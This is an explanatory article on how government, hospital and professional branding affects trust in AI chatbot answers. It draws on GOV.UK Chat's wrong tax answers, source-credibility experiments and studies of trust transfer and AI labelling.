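# How institutional branding affects trust in AI answers

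## Background: how people judge answers they cannot check

Institutional branding of AI answers means showing AI-written text under the name of a government, a hospital, a doctor or another recognised authority. The practice is spreading quickly. *CIVI* (2026), which tests how well AI systems answer civic questions, reports that chatbots at three US agencies (the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) have handled more than 70 million interactions. The US government launched another chatbot on America.gov in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A brand cue is any sign that ties an answer to an institution or profession, such as a logo, a web domain, a job title or a signature. Brand cues may lead people to trust AI answers more than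 the answers' accuracy warrants.

### What goes into a branded answer

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot inside the British government's official app, a series of common tax questions. When asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the chatbot answered that none would arise. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that the tax rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the rise in value even though no money changes hands. Someone who paid £150,000 for a second house and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 would have a gain of £100,000 before deductions. The chatbot's answer is wrong as a general statement, though it would be right for some people, such as someone giving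 away their own home who qualifies for full relief.

The false sentence appeared under a government name although the government had published correct guidance on the point. The GOV.UK guide *Capital Gains Tax* lists special rules for gifts to a spouse, a civil partner or a charity, followed by the line "The normal rules apply for gifts to others." Someone who gives away a property works out the gain from its market value, according to another GOV.UK page, *Tax when you sell your home*.

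The Government Digital Service (GDS) built and runs GOV.UK Chat, a retrieval-augmented generation system. Such a system finds documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. The model uses the documents to write a reply, which is called a grounded answer. The official transparency record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), lists the parts of the version that GDS tested in late 2025. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. GDS removes those likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, then splits the remaining 100,000 or so into roughly 700,000 passages, following the pages' headings. An Amazon model converts each passage and the user's question into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software selects the passages whose numbers are closest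 to the question's. GDS then adjusts the ranking to favour more current and relevant types of document, as its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes.

A Claude model, trained by the American company Anthropic and run by GDS on rented Amazon servers, then sorts the question by type, because a greeting or a request for advice needs different handling from a factual query. For a factual query, the model receives the chosen passages, with GDS's instructions to base the answer on them alone, and writes a reply. A language model then screens the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. If the draft passes, it goes to the user's phone. In GDS's pilots, the whole process took 10.7 seconds on average.

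The government therefore wrote the source pages, the instructions and the screening rules, and it tests the system on samples of questions. GDS reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that subject experts and automated tools together rated 90% of answers accurate, up from 76% at the earliest measurement. But the sentence about the sister was new text from a company's model, and the process has no step for an official to read such a sentence before the user does. The transparency record's entry for human review mentions only the user, whom GDS encourages to check the linked pages. The Department for Work and Pensions is more direct about its own job-search service, stating in its *Work Hub terms of use* that AI answers are "not checked by a person before you see them".

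These differences mostly disappear on the screen. GDS's designers wanted the chatbot to look distinct but to "sit comfortably and recognisably within the GOV.UK brand" (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). One of three opening screens reminds users that AI can make mistakes, and every answer links to the guidance behind it. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) terms go further and make users "responsible for checking the accuracy" of what they read. The general terms for the *GOV.UK app*, which also cover the chatbot, disclaim any guarantee that information is accurate or complete. The GOV.UK brand appears on the entire answer, although the government formally commits to almost nothing about the generated part.

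### How correct pages can lead to a wrong answer

Engineers call it hallucination when an AI tool confidently gives false information, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's page for users, uses the same word. The usual remedy is to ground answers in retrieved text. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) reports that grounding helps a good deal, but that hallucination persists when the retrieved text is irrelevant, outdated or misleading, and that the presence of sources can then make a false answer seem factual. Even when the source pages are flawless, errors can still arise in several ways.

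Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot draws on general GOV.UK guidance but not on the detailed manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. It therefore cannot use rules that are spelled out only in those manuals.

Retrieval can also cause errors. The software looks for passages similar in meaning to the question, and a question about giving a house to a sister closely matches a passage about giving assets to a husband or wife, on which no tax is due. The line that excludes sisters is elsewhere on the same page. A model that received the passage on spouses without that line could give a wrong answer even though everything it received was true. We don't know whether this happened in LITRG's test, because LITRG does not report which passages the system retrieved. But *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison that includes commercial products,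 found that wrong answers mostly arose when the system retrieved text that did not settle the question and the model answered anyway. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) criticises earlier catalogues of errors for overlooking whole classes that arise before the model starts writing.

Systems sometimes retrieve the right text and still write a bad answer. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) tested three families of language model on medical questions and on questions that require combining several facts. Answers were often unfaithful to the retrieved text even when retrieval was good, and retrieval quality was only weakly and inconsistently linked to faithfulness. In a pilot run of one product covered in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, the retrieved passages contained the right answer in a third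 of the failures. Models also answer from their training when the supplied documents don't cover a question. Systems broke a rule against doing this in anywhere from 0 to 98% of such cases, depending on how their makers had set the choice between answering and declining.

An answer can also mislead because the user's question leaves out a relevant fact. LITRG told the chatbot, "My pension is £33,000", and asked whether a heating payment had to be repaid. The chatbot began with a confident no. Under the government's *Winter Fuel Payment* rules, HMRC takes the payment back from anyone whose total income is over £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 of rent or interest would have to repay it. The chatbot then suggested checking total income and linked to the right page, but LITRG was concerned that people would stop at the first line. GDS scores "groundedness", or whether an answer sticks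 to the retrieved content, separately from factual accuracy and completeness. It also notes that answers its assessors mark inaccurate have often dealt with only part of the question.

A user could catch the error about the sister by following the link, but they would have to find one short line, work out what the "normal rules" are, and notice that these contradict the fluent paragraph they have just read. Most people with a tax question ask because they cannot easily do this. They have to judge the answer some other way, and the obvious cue is the name at the top of the screen.

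### Source credibility

Psychologists call this kind of judgement source credibility, meaning how expert and how honest a reader thinks the source of a message is. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes a credible source as one that is "both expert and trustworthy". A source can have one quality without the other. A salesman may know a car well but have a motive to mislead buyers about it, while a sincere friend may know nothing about engines. Many readers consider a tax authority both expert and honest, since it administers the rules and has no obvious motive to misstate them.

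When an AI answer carries the authority's brand, readers judge the authority's expertise and honesty, but a model wrote the answer. Only testing can establish the model's expertise on British tax, and honesty in the ordinary sense barely applies to it. Trust transfer occurs when readers extend their trust in a known institution to something new that appears under its name.

Research on how a source's name affects belief goes back to a programme at Yale after the Second World War, which eCampusOntario's psychology text describes as the study of who says what to whom. Textbooks still cite an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. The articles covered four disputes of the day: whether antihistamines should be sold without a prescription,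 whether an atomic submarine was feasible, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and how television would affect cinemas. Each topic had one article for and one against, with much the same facts in both, and each article was attributed either to a source the students trusted or to one they did not. The submarine article, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

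Five days before the reading, the students filled in an opinion survey that seemed unrelated. It recorded their views on the four topics and their ratings of a long list of sources. About 94% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for Pravda. The students gave their opinions again right after reading and, without advance notice, four weeks later. Sixty-one students were present all three times, and each read four articles, which gave 244 readings for the main analysis.

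Hovland and Weiss took the share of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position and subtracted the share after which a student had moved away. The difference was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, but the gap varied by topic. On atomic submarines, it was 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, while on cinemas the distrusted source, a gossip columnist, did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Each topic figure is based on only 25 to 36 readings, so the averages deserve more weight than any single topic.

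The source names made no detectable difference to what students learned. They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after reading a distrusted one. In this setting, at least, a trusted name did not make people read less carefully, but a lecturer had just asked them to read with care, and people reading on a phone get no such instruction. The names did affect whether students accepted an article and how they judged its reasoning. Among those who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, and 51.2% when it was not. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Readers may be influenced by the name even when they believe they are judging the content.

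Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, leaving net shifts of roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss called the delayed rise a "sleeper effect". They proposed that students forgot the content at the same rate whatever the source, but that a distrusted name also made them resist the argument. This resistance faded as the name stopped coming to mind along with the argument, even if students could still remember the name. In the house example, a person may well sign the papers within four weeks, before the gap has closed. If the explanation carries over to AI, a reader who discounts an answer because a machine wrote it may come to believe it later, once they stop associating the content with the machine. This experiment did not test that possibility.

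The experiment does not quite establish that a good name adds belief, though people often cite it as proof. Hovland and Weiss did not test a version without a named source. They attributed the gap mainly to students rejecting the bad sources, and left finding a neutral baseline to later research. They also chose questions on which opinion was evenly divided, so we cannot tell from their results whether anyone's trust was misplaced.

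### Why people lean on the source

Dual-process accounts of persuasion explain when a source's name will matter most. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed one of the two best-known versions around 1980, and Shelly Chaiken developed the other. In both, people can judge a message by working through its arguments, which takes effort and some knowledge of the subject, or by using a shortcut, such as the rule that experts are usually right. They rely more on the shortcut when they lack either the ability or the motivation to work through the arguments.

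Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the claim about motivation in 1981. They had students listen to strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final examination, which they attributed either to a school class or to a national commission on higher education. Students who believed the examination might come in the next year, and so affect them, responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed it was ten years off responded mainly to their source.

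When money or health is at stake, people will look hard at an answer only if they are able to. Someone giving away a house may be highly motivated but still unable to tell a sound statement about capital gains from an unsound one, so the source remains the best evidence they have. Relying on it is sensible, because nobody can verify everything they are told, and official guidance on tax is usually more reliable than one's own reasoning. It misleads when the name has become a less reliable guide to the quality of the answer and the reader has not noticed. GDS saw signs of this in an early private pilot to which it invited 1,000 users. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users dismissed the risk of error because of the credibility of the GOV.UK brand.

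### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they believe an answer. Reliance is acting on the answer, for example by leaving a gain off a tax return or keeping a heating payment. Trust and reliance often differ. Someone who has given up on a busy helpline may act on a chatbot's answer despite doubting it, and someone else may rate an answer highly but still phone an accountant. Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence of harm, which comes from overreliance, meaning accepting a wrong answer.

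Trust in an answer should rise and fall with how likely the answer is to be right. This is called calibrated trust, and by this standard more trust is neither good nor bad in itself. Suppose a chatbot gets nine answers in ten right. A reader who is 90% confident in every answer is right about the chatbot's overall accuracy, but can't tell which answers are wrong and will probably act on them. A better calibrated reader is more confident in the chatbot's answer about a passport fee than in its answer about the tax on a gift. A reader who believes nothing the chatbot says is also poorly calibrated, and misses a lot of correct information when most of the answers are right.

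Trust inflation is a rise in trust caused by a brand cue without a matching rise in accuracy. To show it, a study has to randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without the brand name, keeping the wording, length, links, warnings and any statement that an AI wrote the text the same. If readers think an answer has a 70% chance of being right without a government logo and an 85% chance with it, the extra 15 percentage points are trust inflation, because the answer itself hasn't changed. Whether this increase is harmful depends on whether readers trusted such answers too little or too much to begin with. If such answers are right 90% of the time, the logo has brought trust closer to their actual accuracy, but if they are right 60% of the time, it has moved trust further away.

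For this reason, the most informative experiments include both right and wrong answers and record what people do as well as what they say. They also need a version in which the AI is unnamed. Comparing only a respected name with a disreputable one would leave the same gap as Hovland and Weiss's study, which had no unnamed source. People sometimes accept a machine's advice instead of checking it themselves, whatever name it carries, a tendency known as automation bias. Without an unnamed AI for comparison, researchers could conclude that a logo caused errors that would have happened without it.

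Even a perfect experiment that keeps the text fixed removes any information that the name carries in real life. Agencies choose their sources and test their systems, and GDS reports that its chatbot scores higher on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants. A person who trusts an answer more because it comes from GOV.UK might be judging reasonably how such answers generally compare with the alternatives, even if the logo adds nothing to that particular answer.

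People disagree about which of these considerations matters most for branded answers. Some think a trusted name leads readers to check less and accept errors they would otherwise have caught. Others think the name matters little compared with the content of the answer and the knowledge that an AI wrote it. Still others argue that official answers deserve extra trust because the institutions behind them use better sources and test more carefully.

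## The view that a trusted name makes people less careful

Much of the evidence that a trusted name can make people careless comes from the British government's research on GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a pilot with 1,000 invited users and analysed 157 survey responses. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful. Some users dismissed the risk of error, and GDS attributed this to the "credibility and duty of care" they associated with GOV.UK.

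People who feel that a government owes them accurate guidance may do more than find it credible. They may also assume that it would not release a tool that could mislead them. That assumption would have been wrong in this pilot, because the chatbot, which then ran on an OpenAI model, occasionally presented false information as fact. GDS judged that its answers were not accurate enough for a government site.

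The Government Digital Service (GDS) found similar attitudes in later tests. Its *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes several months in which designers showed users different logos and styles, some deliberately provocative, to learn which elements mattered. Users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Even after GDS redesigned its warnings, just over a fifth of research participants did not understand that the chatbot could give inaccurate information.

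People who believe that official answers cannot be wrong overlook the model's part in writing them. This belief is better evidence of misplaced trust than a high rating, because someone who gives a chatbot nine out of ten for trust might be judging its reliability correctly. The belief that it can't be wrong is false unless the chatbot is perfect, and GDS's latest accuracy figure is 90%.

Two other misunderstandings in the same tests had no obvious connection with the government. Some users thought errors would arise only if they asked their question badly, and some thought they would spot any error themselves. People could easily believe the same things about ChatGPT. GDS does not report how many users held each belief, or whether fewer did when designers changed the logo, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence the brand caused.

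A government name doesn't raise every expectation. When the Government Digital Service moved the chatbot into its app, users reported that it felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. People may expect such a tool to be honest and well checked but technically unimpressive.

### How a name could stop people checking

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people deal with errors in AI answers. They distinguish relying on an answer from two steps that may come before it, skepticism and verification. Skepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification is comparing it with another source, which may or may not reveal the error.

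A trusted name most plausibly makes people less careful by making them less likely to doubt an answer in the first place. People in ordinary conversation seldom question what they hear unless something prompts them to, and someone using an official chatbot is usually focused on finishing a task. An unfamiliar name or a clumsy sentence might raise some doubt, but a fluent answer under a government crest gives the user little reason to question it. Someone who never doubts the answer will not open a linked guide, however clear the guide is. If this is right, making answers easier to check will mostly help people who already suspect a problem.

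Organisations may make people even less careful by the way they promote their tools. Blanchard and colleagues argue that describing an AI tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked, which works against the organisation's own disclaimers. For example, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) presents the app's answers as "grounded in official government information" and rooted in "the principles of clarity, accuracy and trust", while the app warns that AI can make mistakes.

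### How trust transfers to a chatbot

Trust transfer happens in several steps. Suppose someone has dealt with a tax authority for years and has always found its letters correct. They then come across an unfamiliar chatbot and conclude from the logo and web address that it belongs to the authority. They cannot assess the chatbot itself, so they rely on their existing judgement of the authority. This raises their trust in the chatbot directly, and also indirectly by making it seem less risky to use. They therefore become more willing to use it.

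*Trusting Humans or Bots* (2025) treats relying on a trusted name as a way to simplify an uncertain decision, which works when people see the familiar source and the new one as closely related. But people judge that relationship by the shared name. Whether their trust is warranted depends on how much of the authority's expertise and checking went into the answer, which they usually can't see.

The same paper reports an experiment with 318 Chinese adults, who imagined using a government website to find an office's opening hours. They first read a news report that either praised the government's integrity and professionalism or described it as inefficient and lacking integrity. They then learned that the system had assigned them either a staff member or a chatbot. Finally, they rated their trust in government, the risk of using the service, their trust in the service and their intention to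 use it.

Participants who trusted the government more also trusted the service more. Other things equal, those one standard deviation higher in trust in government were about a third of a standard deviation higher in trust in the service (a standardised coefficient of 0.36). There was also an indirect link through perceived risk. Participants who trusted the government more perceived less risk (−0.36), and those who perceived less risk trusted the service more (−0.34). The product of these two coefficients is about 0.12, so the indirect link was a third as strong as the direct one. Trust in the service strongly predicted the intention to use it (0.64).

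Participants' trust in the government carried over less to chatbots than to human staff. One explanation in the paper is that people can hold an identifiable official responsible for a mistake, but not a program. However, participants who saw little risk and had high trust in the government trusted the chatbot more than the staff. Many users of official chatbots may fit that description, since they bring routine questions to an institution they respect. They are probably also the least inclined to check the answers.

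The news reports were meant to create differences in trust, but the analysis used participants' own ratings of the government. Some people are more trusting in general, which could account for part of the link between trust in the government and trust in the chatbot. Participants also never saw an answer from the chatbot, so the experiment could not measure whether the transferred trust made them less careful.

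The effect may not hold everywhere. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, ran a survey experiment in Estonia using short fictional scenarios. People's intention to use government chatbots was related to how useful they thought the chatbots were and how much they trusted technology, but not to their trust in government. Trust transfer theory predicts that trust in government is linked to use, although intending to use a chatbot is different from believing its answers.

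### Which names people say they prefer

When people choose between chatbots, many favour the official one. In July 2024, the Canadian Digital Service invited 3% of visitors to Canada.ca to take part in a study of trust in AI, and 1,513 Canadians did. One question showed three chatbots replying to someone who had applied for a passport "ages ago" and wanted to know when it would come. Of the participants, 47% said they would most trust a custom Canada.ca chatbot, 20% chose Google's, 10% chose Bing's and 23% trusted all three equally. Comments suggested that people expected a custom tool to have the most up-to-date information and to be easier to use.

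The three replies differed, though. Bing's listed general processing times, with no source link at the top. Google's gave a short summary with links. The Canada.ca mock-up asked when the person had applied and then linked to the page where they could check their application's status. It was arguably the most helpful reply, and people might have preferred it even with the names removed. The participants were also already users of a government website. Across the study as a whole, another 957 visitors from abroad gave similar responses, so the results probably don't depend on loyalty to one's own government.

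Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* expressed similar preferences. Sixteen of the 18 said that the institution behind an AI system influenced their trust, and they preferred universities and university hospitals to private companies. Two of the 18 added that a good name might persuade them to try a system, but that its accuracy would decide whether they adopted it. Radiologists can compare a system's output with their own reading of a scan, which most people with a medical question cannot do.

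People also trust some institutions more than others. The older adults in *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* generally distrusted chatbots, but wanted any health chatbot to carry a name such as the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They considered well-known clinics less politicised than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A participant in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* would trust the National Health Service (NHS) but was "not quite sure I trust the government". The same name may reassure one reader and make another wary, and a study that reports only its average effect could miss both reactions.

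### Chatbots on government pages

*AI chatbots in public services* (2023) describes an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy. In November 2023, BIT tested chatbots on official web pages with just over 5,000 UK adults. Participants used a government or NHS page to answer three questions about a landlord who wanted to raise the rent by 35% and three about constipation in a child. BIT randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the page. One had no chatbot. Two had a chatbot in the corner, either plain or with a cartoon character called Arthur. In the other two, the chatbot filled the top of the page, and one of these began by explaining the limits of AI advice and how BIT had programmed the chatbot.

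| Version of the page | Participants | Found the information trustworthy | Confident in their own answers | Thought government should use AI for such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1,090 | 92% | 78% | 63% |
| Plain chatbot in corner | 1,026 | 92% | 79% | 75% |
| Cartoon chatbot in corner | 1,014 | 92% | 77% | 72% |
| Whole-page chatbot | 975 | 90% | 76% | 77% |
| Whole-page chatbot stating AI's limits | 914 | 89% | 75% | 77% |

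People who had access to a chatbot were more likely to call AI in general trustworthy. In its article on the experiment, BIT reports 63% with a chatbot and 56% without. Its slides give lower figures: 46% without a chatbot, 53% and 56% with the two corner chatbots, and 59% with each of the whole-page chatbots. BIT doesn't explain the discrepancy, but in both the article and the slides, trust was at least seven percentage points higher with a chatbot. The message about AI's limits did not reduce trust.

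BIT suggests two reasons for the rise. Participants with a chatbot found the task easier, which may have warmed them to AI. Alternatively, people trust government websites, and an AI tool gains validity from appearing on one. The second explanation is trust transfer, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name because all five versions were on government or NHS pages. BIT would have needed to test the same chatbot on an unbranded page as well.

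BIT warns that people who trust a tool may put in less effort and end up "falling asleep at the wheel". The groups with a chatbot answered slightly fewer questions correctly. But only 40% of the people offered a chatbot sent it a message (about half for the whole-page versions), and those who did were more accurate than those who didn't. BIT read the conversations and found that the chatbot had not given inaccurate information, so the lower scores can't be the result of people accepting false answers. BIT thinks the chatbot distracted people from a short, clearly written page. The better scores of those who used it don't prove that it helped, because more engaged people may have been more likely to try it.

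Trust in AI rose, but trust in the information on the page was the same or slightly lower in every group with a chatbot. Encountering a chatbot on an official site may improve people's opinion of AI without making them believe any particular answer more.

### One model under two names

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) compared a German university's chatbot with ChatGPT when both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The university had put its name and colours on the screen but changed very little of the underlying system, although users could switch to other models. Of the 526 students and staff who answered a survey in spring 2025, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each on scales from 1 to 5. They trusted the university's chatbot more (an average of 3.60, compared with 3.08 for ChatGPT) and were less likely to say that it made things up (3.23, compared with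 3.85).

The researchers then gave both chatbots 50 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the university's chatbot did slightly better on a much larger test of recognising false statements (72% correct compared with 70%). The university's chatbot seemed to its users to make noticeably fewer errors, but neither test gives much reason to think that it did.

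This is consistent with the name making people less alert, but the two chatbots differed in other ways. ChatGPT always displayed a reminder that it could make mistakes, while the university warned people only on the login page. The university also kept conversations out of model training, and its users had far fewer privacy concerns, so some of their extra trust may have been justified. The researchers also found no significant difference in trust between people who used only the university's chatbot and people who used only ChatGPT.

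Hannig and colleagues found no sign that people with more confidence in the university favoured its chatbot by a wider margin, as they should have if the additional trust had come from the university. Those people gave higher trust ratings to both chatbots, perhaps because they are more trusting in general. Participants also reported being about equally cautious with both, for instance in checking important information elsewhere (4.18 for the university's chatbot and 4.13 for ChatGPT). Their answers to the three questions about caution were not very consistent with one another, so the scale may have missed a real difference. The researchers suggest that branding might make people less likely to notice errors in passing without changing deliberate habits such as looking things up.

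### Attempts to isolate the name

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the institution's name on identical AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues call the effect of a branded interface "understudied". None of the 18 studies they list on how people respond to AI advice varied the organisation behind the answer.

The nearest equivalent is a study from rural India, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), in which 61 community health workers saw mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same health advice. The first was neutral, with a picture of a robot. The second had the health department's name and emblem, and began answers with phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". The third referred to what most local health workers do, and the fourth told stories about individual colleagues. The researchers asked the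 workers which chatbots they preferred and whether they would follow various pieces of advice, half of which were wrong.

The health department's chatbot was the least popular, and every worker who had to choose between it and the neutral chatbot picked the neutral one. The department's chatbot also reduced overreliance, because its bureaucratic tone led workers to pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best and often trusted it even when it was wrong.

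The health department's chatbot had the opposite effect from what we would expect if a trusted name made people careless. But Wadhwa and colleagues changed the wording along with the name and emblem, and the stern wording may have put people on guard when a logo alone would not. Health workers also know many of the department's guidelines already, which may help them spot a false version, while a member of the public asking about capital gains tax doesn't have that advantage. The favourite chatbot's results fit the carelessness view better, but the trusted source in that case was a colleague, not an institution.

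*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which the labels on medical answers named a profession instead of an institution. Participants rated accurate AI answers as more trustworthy when they were labeled as a doctor's, but the label had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers. If that pattern is reliable, the label helped people tell good answers from bad ones, though the experiment may have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers.

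Readers also have to notice a name before it can affect them. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 383 German adults a short text about nutrition and stated directly below it that ChatGPT had written it. Only 41.5% correctly identified the source when asked afterwards. A crown at the top of an app is harder to miss than a line under a text, but most readers might not notice a small crest or signature below an answer.

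### Why stated trust is not enough

People may not know how much a name affects them, as Hovland and Weiss's experiment suggested. Their answers in surveys and interviews may therefore understate the effect of a name or logo as easily as they exaggerate it.

Preferences are even weaker evidence of trust inflation, because they don't show how likely people think each chatbot is to be right. Among the 47% who chose the Canada.ca chatbot, some may have expected it to be right 95% of the time and others 60%. If it were right 80% of the time, the first group would trust it too much and the second too little.

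Researchers would have to record behaviour to detect carelessness. GDS, for example, could show people the same answers with and without the crown logo and count how often they open the source links before making a decision. Half the answers would need to be wrong, so GDS would have to use volunteers and invented cases, because it could not reasonably give wrong answers to people with real tax bills.

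## The view that the AI label and the content matter more than the name

Sceptics think that branding has little influence on how people judge AI answers. Many people become wary when text is labelled as AI-generated, and sceptics think a crest or professional title does little to reassure them. Sceptics also argue that people accept or reject an answer largely because of its content. If so, the overconfident users of GOV.UK Chat may have been responding more to fluent, plausible answers than to the crown logo.

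### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether a professional title makes an AI more credible. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. One person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, another whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and a third whether to freeze her eggs.

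The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three stated sources for the replies. The first was Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse answering through an online patient portal. The second was an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, and the third was ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not purpose-built for clinical use. The wording of the advice did not depend on the source.

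| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Patient should follow it (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) | Honesty and goodwill of the source (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 | 4.76 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 | 4.81 |

On the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort (the first two columns), participants clearly preferred the human nurse on every measure, but the specialist title gave the AI nurse no advantage over ChatGPT. The AI nurse's advice scored 0.08 points lower than ChatGPT's for credibility, and the published standard errors make a true advantage of more than about 0.1 points unlikely.

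Landrum and colleagues expected people to treat the title of nurse as a sign of expertise, and they suggest several reasons why it made no difference. Each participant saw only one source, so nobody compared the AI nurse with ChatGPT directly. ChatGPT is also familiar, while nobody had come across this AI nurse. And people may already believe that general chatbots know a lot about medicine.

### Advice that fits common sense

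For the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort, the researchers also varied the advice. Half the participants read expected advice, such as eating less saturated fat or seeking emergency care at once. The other half read accurate but surprising advice. It endorsed full-fat dairy alongside fewer carbohydrates, and recommended treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

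Expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice scored 3.12, a gap of 0.34. The gaps between the human nurse and the two AI sources were about as large (0.40 and 0.32). Content mattered more than source when participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice. Expected advice scored 0.28 higher than surprising advice, while the human nurse scored only 0.16 higher than the AI nurse and 0.14 higher than ChatGPT. Surprising advice lost more credibility when the stakes were higher (0.48 for chest discomfort and 0.20 for diet), and the source had no detectable effect on this loss.

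The answers about egg freezing followed a similar pattern. Conservative-leaning advice, which stressed starting a family and conceiving naturally, scored 3.06 for credibility, compared with 3.42 for neutral advice. Again, the stated source made no detectable difference to this gap.

The experiment shows that a modest change in content can matter as much as replacing a nurse with a machine, but not that content generally matters more than the source. The size of these content effects depends on how strange the researchers made the advice, and stranger advice would presumably have lost more credibility.

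Participants trusted the surprising advice less because it conflicted with their expectations, even though it was accurate. This suggests that people pay attention to what they read, which might reassure sceptics, but judging content this way would not have helped the person giving a house to their sister. Most people would probably expect no tax on a gift, because no money changes hands, so the chatbot's false answer fits common sense better than the true one. A reader might accept the false answer with or without a government logo. This is an extrapolation, because Landrum and colleagues did not test clearly wrong advice.

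### People who distrust doctors

The title did matter to people who were sceptical of medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured this scepticism by asking participants how far they agreed with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Participants who agreed more strongly tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT (−0.04). They also tended to rate the human nurse somewhat lower for honesty and goodwill (−0.13).

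Landrum and colleagues think the AI nurse appealed to these people because it seemed to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment. ChatGPT is also independent of the establishment, but nothing in its description suggested medical training. The analysis was exploratory and the link is weak, with scepticism accounting for about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's competence ratings.

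Even so, this finding complicates the null result. If more sceptical people preferred the AI nurse to ChatGPT and the overall averages were equal, less sceptical people must have leaned towards ChatGPT. A hospital that put its own name on an AI nurse might reverse both reactions, because it would remove the independence that the sceptical group seemed to like.

### Advice labelled as AI

Two earlier experiments, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), tested whether a doctor's involvement would make people trust AI advice more. They used four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a doctor had edited and checked them. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI had, and others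 that a doctor and an AI had worked together. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230 participants who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

In the first experiment, people rated the doctor's answers as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations, a small difference by the usual conventions. They rated the joint answers 0.29 standard deviations below the doctor's, no better than the AI's alone. The second experiment produced the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow advice when they believed an AI had played any part in it.

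This matters to the sceptics' case because the joint label adds a respected profession to an AI answer. In the second experiment, participants shown this label read that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's text, but on average they did not rate the answer any higher for it. However, the doctor was anonymous, and no hospital or health service endorsed the answer.

Participants found the answers equally easy to understand under all three labels, so the AI label did not lower every rating. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so when they believed a doctor ran it and 18.5% when they believed it was an AI chatbot. People who rate AI advice as less reliable may therefore be just as willing to try the tool, though saving a link is a much smaller step than following medical advice.

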